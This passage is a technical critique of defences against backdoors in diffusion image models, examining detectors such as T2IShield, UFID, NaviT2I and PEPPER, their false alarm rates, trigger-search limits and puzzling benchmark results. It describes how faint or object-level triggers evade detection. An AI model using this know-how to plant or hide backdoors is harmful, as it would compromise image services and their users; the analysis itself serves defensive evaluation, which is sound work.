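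Truong and Le's test of PureDiffusion's two detection conditions has a serious problem, because the false alarm rates it reports are inconsistent. When the attacker made the trigger resemble ordinary noise, the condition based on KL divergence detected only 23.7 per cent of backdoored models, while the condition based on images detected 96.5 per cent. When one model had three different targets, the KL condition detected 97.1 per cent and the image condition 52.5 per cent. Using both conditions therefore makes sense, but a rule that flags a model when either condition holds can't raise fewer false alarms than one condition alone. Yet for triggers that resemble noise, Truong and Le report that the combined rule passed 99.2 per cent of clean models, while the KL condition alone passed only 92.9 per cent. These rates can't come from the same models and thresholds, so the combined rule's real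 false alarm rate is uncertain.

### Does every trigger leave a shift that a defender can recover?

A trigger that adds a fixed pattern to the noise must shift it enough for the model to recognise the trigger. Suppose the backdoor should activate on 99 per cent of triggered inputs and on fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary ones. Even an ideal detector inside the network would need the trigger to move the noise by about $2.3+3.1=5.4$ standard deviations. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is less than 0.1 per value, against noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a trigger that is distinctive as a whole can be very faint at every point.

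Finding such a pattern is much harder than recognising it. For small images, An and colleagues average the network's output over 100 noise samples at each update, which leaves a random error of about 0.1 per value. With $\lambda=0.5$, a white box with a value of 1 shifts the output by 0.5, well above the error. InviBackdoor limits its trigger to 0.2, so the shift would be at most 0.1. Many updates average out some of the error, but the small shift could be one reason why the repair had no effect on InviBackdoor in BackdoorDM. Repeating the inversion with several thousand noise samples per update would test this explanation and take little compute.

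Han and colleagues claim that UIBDiffusion's faint trigger escapes existing detectors. PureDiffusion scored 96.5 per cent on triggers that resemble noise, which suggests that faint triggers can sometimes be recovered. But those triggers came from Truong and Le's own test, so the result doesn't refute the claim about UIBDiffusion. Zhang and colleagues included UIBDiffusion when they tested their merging defence, but plain averaging alone reduced the attack's success rate to zero, so the test doesn't show whether their defence works against it.

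Recovering a trigger may also not be enough to tell whether a model has a backdoor. *TEMPO-Diffusion* reports that Elijah often recovered a trigger from its models, but that many of the resulting images were too weak or ambiguous to reveal the backdoor. The defender had to run the inversion separately for each class of image, generate 512 images for every recovered trigger and inspect them by hand. This account of a defence comes from an attack paper, but the workload is easy to check. With ten classes and three restarts per class, someone would have to inspect 15,360 images for a single model.

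Clean models can also respond to faint patterns, as the attack in *TooBad* requires, so an inversion method might find such a pattern in a model that nobody has tampered with. Detectors therefore depend on a difference of degree between clean and backdoored models, which researchers have to measure on many clean models.

Some newer defences look for signs of a backdoor without recovering the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) compares the noise that the model predicts at neighbouring denoising steps and looks for differences that are unusual for clean generation. This could work even when inversion fails, but because it judges individual samples as the model generates them, it can't vet a model in advance unless the defender happens to supply the trigger. Wang and colleagues say that existing defences mainly target ordinary image generation, and that nobody has verified whether they protect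 the internal features that some diffusion models learn for other tasks.

### What a test of these defences must include

Developers should fix $\lambda$, the thresholds and the length of the search before they see the test models, and the test should include some attacks they didn't use to develop the defence. Changing the trigger image in BadDiffusion doesn't make it a new attack, and BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion should count as one family. The test should also include faint triggers, targets that vary from image to image, and backdoors trained for DDIM sampling, since each violates an assumption of at least one defence. Ideally, someone outside the team that built the defence would choose the triggers.

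The evaluator should choose clean models as carefully as backdoored ones. An and colleagues downloaded their clean models from Hugging Face or trained them on clean data, but attackers often fine-tune an existing model, so a detector could partly be detecting the fine-tuning. For each backdoored model, the evaluator should fine-tune the same original model for equally long on clean images and check whether the detector classifies it as clean. To claim a false alarm rate below 1 per cent, the evaluator would need about 380 independent clean models with no false alarms. The evaluator should also group results by original model, so that twenty copies of one model with different triggers aren't counted as twenty independent tests.

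After a repair, the evaluator should test the attacker's trigger and then run the inversion again to look for other patterns that still work. To interpret MSE, the evaluator needs two reference values, one from a clean model given the triggered noise and one from the same model given ordinary noise. FID should be computed on at least 10,000 images before and after the repair. As a control, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on the same clean images without the removal terms. This control would have shown how much of InviBackdoor's 39-point improvement came from ordinary training. The evaluator should also repair clean models and measure how much quality they lose, because false alarms will lead to some clean models being repaired.

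## Testing defences against text triggers

A service that runs a text-to-image model can read every prompt, so it can look for text triggers while the model is in use. Most defences against text triggers work this way. They can flag a triggered prompt, neutralise it so that the user still gets a normal picture, or repair the model so that the trigger stops working. Each job needs its own scores:

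| Job | Triggered prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the prompt | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| Neutralise the prompt | ASR, and how much of the user's request survives | FID and clean accuracy with the defence switched on |
| Repair the model | The same, on prompts that the repair did not use | FID and clean accuracy after the repair |

The ASR is not enough for any of them. A service that refused every prompt would have an ASR of zero.

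### How T2IShield detects a triggered prompt

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attempts all three jobs. Its detectors examine the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token affects each part of the picture. In an ordinary prompt, the maps for "dog" and "beach" have different shapes. Wang and colleagues found that when a prompt contains the trigger, the other tokens' maps resemble the trigger's. They suggest this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce its target.

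Their simpler detector averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps and measures how much the maps differ from one another:

$$F=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\| .$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$, $\bar M$ is the average of all $L$ maps, and the vertical bars denote the square root of the summed squared differences. The detector flags a prompt if $F$ is below 2.5. A second detector computes a covariance matrix from the maps and classifies it with a linear classifier trained on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 ordinary prompts. Each detector takes about a hundredth of a second per prompt.

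Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on RickRolling and VillanDiffusion, using triggers that were not in the training data. They report an average F1 score of 86.5 per cent for the threshold and 88.9 per cent for the covariance detector. F1 combines the detection rate $R$ with the precision $P$, which is the share of alarms that are real:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

This score can hide a large difference. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold using only RickRolling prompts, it caught 71.0 per cent of VillanDiffusion's prompts with a precision of 86.4 per cent. A threshold set on VillanDiffusion caught 98.2 per cent with a precision of 63.3 per cent. The F1 scores are 77.5 and 76.9 per cent. But the test had equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, so the false alarm rate is

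$$f=\frac{R(1-P)}{P},$$

which is about 11 per cent for one threshold and 57 per cent for the other.

### Why most alarms would be false

In real use, triggered prompts are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.99\times0.001}{0.99\times0.001+0.01\times0.999}\approx0.09 .$$

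In a million prompts, the detector would raise 990 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. To support a claim that the rate is that low, an evaluator would need to test roughly 3,000 ordinary prompts without a false alarm.

The same calculation gives a very different picture of T2IShield's precision. The last two columns follow from Wang and colleagues' averages:

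| Detector | Attack | Detection rate | Precision in the test | False alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | RickRolling | 97.8% | 92.5% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Threshold | VillanDiffusion | 95.8% | 66.1% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Covariance | RickRolling | 85.8% | 96.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 95.0% | 80.2% | 23% | 0.4% |

The false alarm rate depends on the attack because the ordinary prompts also run through the backdoored model. VillanDiffusion's fine-tuning may have changed the attention maps for all prompts, with or without the trigger.

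These rates are also less precise than a test set of 6,000 prompts suggests. Each of the eight triggers should have appeared in about 375 prompts. But 15 of the 16 detection rates for individual triggers are whole percentages, which would be unlikely with 375 prompts per trigger but expected with 100.

A service can make a weak detector more useful by grouping its alarms by word. If a trigger word appears in 100 prompts, the detector with 99 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms flags about 99 of them, but it flags only about one in 100 prompts containing an ordinary word. The trigger then stands out, even though most individual alarms are false. This works only if the trigger is a fixed word or phrase and the false alarms don't also cluster on particular words. Running the detector on a clean model with the same prompts would show which words cause false alarms.

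### Attacks that replace only one object

Both attacks in T2IShield's tests replace the whole picture. This matters because Lin and colleagues found that the attention maps of different words become similar under an attack with a fixed target image, but not when EvilEdit replaces one object. With EvilEdit, the rest of the picture still depends on the other words in the prompt, such as "bench", "beach" or "umbrella", so the maps for those words should stay distinct. *PEPPER* also reports that the maps do not become similar under EvilEdit or the Textual Inversion attack.

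Similar maps therefore seem to indicate that something controls the whole image, which not every backdoor does. An evaluator could separate the target's effect from the attack's by planting two RickRolling backdoors, one that replaces the whole prompt and one that replaces only the dog, and running T2IShield on both.

UFID, which Guan and colleagues presented in 2025, looks for a similar sign in the images. It generates a picture from each of several variations of a prompt. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, it then builds a graph in which every picture is a node and every pair has a similarity score. If small changes to the prompt hardly change the pictures, UFID treats the prompt as suspicious. This needs no access to the weights, but each check takes several generations. A fixed target image should be easy to catch this way,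 but a backdoor that only turns the dog into a cat may be harder because the rest of the picture can still vary.

Two detectors from 2025 monitor the model's behaviour during generation. Dynamic Attention Analysis tracks how attention features change from step to step instead of averaging them over time. NaviT2I, from *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, measures how much each token changes neuron activity in the early denoising steps, when triggers tend to cause unusually large changes. The paper claims that NaviT2I is more accurate and faster than earlier detectors on a range of attacks.

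*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares NaviT2I, UFID and T2IShield on several older attacks. The table shows the share of inputs each detector flagged. The first row is for a clean model, which has no backdoor, so it gives a false alarm rate.

| Model | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield, threshold | T2IShield, covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |
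| VillanDiffusion | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
| RickRolling | 68.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| Personalisation attack | 100% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 27.9% |
| BadT2I | 96.0% | 46.5% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| EvilEdit | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |

T2IShield flags BadT2I's prompts barely more often than it flags inputs to a clean model. NaviT2I catches nearly all of BadT2I's prompts, but no detector catches even 40 per cent of EvilEdit's. EvilEdit's trigger can be a phrase of ordinary words such as "beautiful cat", and drawing a zebra instead of a cat may change the network's activity no more than an ordinary noun does.

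The paper presents an attack that is hard to detect, and this attack looks more impressive if the detectors do well on older ones. That makes the low detection rates for EvilEdit and BadT2I more convincing. The false alarm rates are far too high for routine use. Even for the personalisation attack, where NaviT2I caught every triggered prompt, only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real if one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger.

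### Finding the trigger and erasing it

After T2IShield flags a prompt, it searches for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half and generating a picture from one half. If that picture resembles the original, the search continues in that half. Otherwise it tries the other half. The search ends when it reaches a single token. If neither half reproduces the picture, T2IShield dismisses the flag. On 1,000 triggered and 1,000 ordinary prompts, Wang and colleagues report a best F1 score of 86.4 per cent, using CLIP to compare the pictures.

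This search assumes that the trigger works without the rest of the prompt. In the dog-to-cat version of BadT2I, the backdoor produces a cat only when the prompt contains both the trigger and "dog". If the search splits the prompt between them, neither half should produce the cat, and T2IShield would discard a correct detection. A two-word trigger causes the same problem at the last split unless one of the words activates the backdoor by itself.

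The search takes about 39 seconds per prompt on the graphics card that Wang and colleagues used, compared with 14 seconds to generate a picture. They argue that the extra time stays manageable because the detector passes on only a small subset of prompts. But at the false alarm rates in their VillanDiffusion test, the service would also search 23 per cent of ordinary prompts with the covariance detector, adding an average of about 9 seconds per ordinary prompt. With the threshold detector it would search 49 per cent, and the average time added would be longer than the time needed to generate a picture.

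To repair the model, Wang and colleagues tried two existing methods for editing concepts out of image generators. ReFACT edits the text encoder, and UCE edits the cross-attention layers. Each edit makes the trigger behave like an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues then generated pictures for 16 triggers, with 100 prompts each, and measured the ASR and the CLIP similarity to pictures from the same prompts without the trigger:

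| Measure | Before repair | After UCE | After ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 97% | 20% | 1% |
| Similarity to the normal picture | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The second measure is necessary because a defence can remove the target without restoring the image the user wanted. UCE reduced the ASR to zero for all eight RickRolling triggers, but the average similarity for those triggers rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. UCE had no effect on the ASR for three of the VillanDiffusion triggers.

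ReFACT's result is much better, although it applies only to triggers that the defence has already located. ReFACT also worked on VillanDiffusion, even though it edits the text encoder and VillanDiffusion's backdoor is in the denoising network. The edit presumably stops the trigger's original vectors from reaching the network but leaves the backdoor in place, so other wording that produces similar vectors could still activate it. Near-trigger tests after the repair would show whether this happens.

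Both measures come from triggered prompts, so neither would reveal damage to the model's output on ordinary ones. If the search does not rule out a false alarm, the service erases a harmless word such as "dog", and the model may then stop drawing dogs.

### The zeros in BackdoorDM

In their benchmark, Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield and textual perturbation, a defence that alters the words of the prompt. They report that with T2IShield, the ASR, the preservation rate and the clean accuracy all fall by exactly their starting values, so all three are zero after the defence, even for prompts that never contained a trigger.

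Someone who looked only at the ASR would conclude that T2IShield had removed every backdoor. With the other two scores, it is clear that the defended system produced nothing the judge could recognise, or that the evaluation failed. At least four things could have caused this:

- T2IShield flagged every prompt, and the evaluation counted each blocked prompt as a failure on every question.
- The repair damaged the model so badly that it generated only black images or noise.
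- The model generated normal images, but they never reached GPT-4o, and the software recorded the missing answers as "no".
- The defended run produced no scores, and the software subtracted the starting values from zero.

A damaged model seems a less likely cause than missing images or answers. Even RickRolling's cat pictures, which had little to do with the prompt, had a preservation rate of 5.5 per cent. A rate of exactly zero requires images with hardly any content. The threshold detector could have flagged every prompt if its threshold didn't suit the model, but in the comparison with NaviT2I and UFID it flagged only 11.4 per cent of inputs to a clean model. Counting the saved images and looking at a few would quickly rule out most of these explanations.

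The result for textual perturbation is also strange, but for a different reason. Lin and colleagues report that this defence raised BadT2I's ASR by 43 points. For the dog-to-cat version, which started at 40.3 per cent, that would mean an ASR of about 83 per cent. The reported rise can't be a fall printed with the wrong sign for this version, because an ASR of 40.3 per cent can't fall by 43 points.

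The defence could have helped the attacker. In the dog-to-cat attack, the word "dog" works against the backdoor, so if the perturbation misspelled "dog" but left the trigger intact, the model could generate more cats. Alternatively, the altered prompts might produce cats without the backdoor, for instance if a replacement word suggested one. Measuring how often a clean model generates cats from the same altered prompts would show which explanation is right.

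### Changing the prompt

Textual perturbation, from a 2024 workshop paper by Chew and colleagues, tries to break the trigger by replacing words with synonyms, translating parts of the prompt and changing individual characters. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* credits it with a strong effect on preventing activation but criticises it for failing to detect triggered prompts. Detection is the wrong test, because a defence that neutralises every trigger doesn't need to identify the prompts that contain one, though it must leave ordinary prompts usable.

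Textual perturbation often fails to preserve a prompt's meaning. Changing one character can turn "cat" into "car" or "pen" into "pan". In a test with an EvilEdit backdoor for "mb pen", *PEPPER* reports that FID worsened from 12.05 without a defence to 85.11 with textual perturbation. All four developers of textual perturbation also worked on *PEPPER*, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of perturbation.

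PEPPER, their newer method, uses a language model to rewrite the prompt with a different meaning but a similar-looking picture in mind. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". This is meant to move the prompt far enough from the trigger to avoid nearby phrases that also activate the backdoor. The language model also adds small details, because *PEPPER* found that some attacks work less well with long prompts.

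The paper offers a short argument for the effect of length. In a cross-attention layer, the attention that one image position gives to the $M$ text tokens adds up to 1. If every token got an equal share, the trigger would receive

$$A_{\text{trigger}}=\frac1M ,$$

so doubling the number of tokens would halve its influence. The argument is only suggestive. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens, so $M$ is always the same, and what matters is how many tokens compete seriously for attention. A trained backdoor can also give its trigger far more than an equal share. VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" trigger had an ASR of 97 per cent on long prompts without a defence.

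Rewriting a prompt can also change what the user gets. For the short prompt "a photo of sks", where "sks" is the trigger, the language model wrote a description of matte-black sporting rifles on a workbench, evidently because SKS is also the name of a rifle. The defence counts as successful because the target didn't appear, even if the image isn't what the user wanted.

### PEPPER's comparison on long prompts

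*PEPPER* compares its method with T2IShield and UFID on 100 MS-COCO captions per trigger. These are the success rates according to GPT-4o:

| Attack and trigger | No defence | T2IShield | UFID | PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling, U+0B20 | 52% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| RickRolling, U+0585 | 59% | 19% | 38% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 97% | 95% | 0% | 73% |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 39% | 34% | 0% | 3% |
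| VillanDiffusion, "[V]" | 41% | 30% | 0% | 12% |
| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 42% | 48% | 37% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 42% | 53% | 21% | 0% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 5% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The column without a defence shows that EvilEdit already failed on long prompts, so PEPPER's low rates there don't show that the defence works. With short prompts, PEPPER reduced EvilEdit's success rate from 100 per cent to zero for "mb pen" and to 21 per cent for "beautiful cat". The strongest evidence for PEPPER comes from RickRolling and Textual Inversion, where it reduced rates of 42 to 59 per cent to zero. It works poorly against "latte coffee", and with short prompts it doesn't stop that trigger at all.

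T2IShield seems to increase the success of Textual Inversion, but each rate is based on 100 images, so an increase of 6 or 11 points could be chance. Its failure on "latte coffee" is harder to explain, because VillanDiffusion is one of the attacks it was built on. Wang and colleagues reported that ReFACT reduced the ASR to zero for "latte" and "coffee" as separate triggers. T2IShield searches for a single token, so it may have failed to find the two-word phrase.

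UFID stops VillanDiffusion completely, but the comparison doesn't include UFID's false alarm rate. The clean-model test suggests that UFID might also block 18.7 per cent of ordinary prompts, which would make this result less impressive.

*PEPPER* leaves UFID out of the FID comparison, on the grounds that FID makes no sense for a method that only detects. An FID for the pictures UFID lets through would mostly depend on which prompts it had blocked. The false alarm rate directly measures how often UFID blocks users' harmless prompts.

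For the other two defences, FID measures the effect on clean captions. Averaged over the nine backdoored models, it is 25.4 without a defence, 26.5 with T2IShield and 34.2 with PEPPER. *PEPPER* describes the change as slight and attributes it to small visual adjustments, but the rise of almost nine points is larger than most of the attacks cause. Part of the rise may come from the added details, which make the pictures less like MS-COCO photographs without making them worse. Clean accuracy, with questions taken from the user's original prompt, would separate this effect from a real loss of quality.

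*PEPPER* claims that T2IShield destroys the meaning of triggered prompts, and illustrates this with a skiing scene from which the people vanish after T2IShield's repair. FID on clean captions can't test this claim either. Showing how common such losses are would require measuring how often each defence preserves the meaning of triggered prompts.

PEPPER works about as well with a small open language model as with a commercial one. On long prompts, its average success rate is 9.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B and 10.4 per cent with GPT-4.1.

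### Combining defences

*PEPPER* recommends combining its rewriting with other defences. It claims an attack success rate of zero for every trigger on short prompts when UFID is added. That holds when GPT-4o judges the images, but CLIP still detects the target in 30 per cent of images for the trigger "beautiful cat" and 12 per cent for VillanDiffusion's "[V]".

On long prompts, PEPPER combined with T2IShield has an average FID of 25.9, much better than the 34.2 for PEPPER alone. This is puzzling, because if the combined system rewrote every prompt, its FID should be about as high as PEPPER's. It may rewrite only the prompts that T2IShield flags, which would leave most ordinary prompts unchanged. But then Textual Inversion should still get through, since its prompts don't show the sign that T2IShield looks for, and yet the combined system reduced that attack to zero.

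Both results are possible if T2IShield flagged those prompts and only its repair failed, but in the separate detection tests it flagged at most 36.4 per cent of the prompts for a personalisation attack. The two scores may instead describe different systems, if the ASR test rewrote every prompt and the FID test did not. Publishing the share of triggered and ordinary prompts that the combined system rewrote would show which explanation is right.

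Attackers can also adapt. *PEPPER* acknowledges that future backdoors may be able to handle long prompts. Such a backdoor would remove half of the method's advantage. A fair test would therefore include an attack trained on long captions and report a clean model's rate on the same rewritten prompts.
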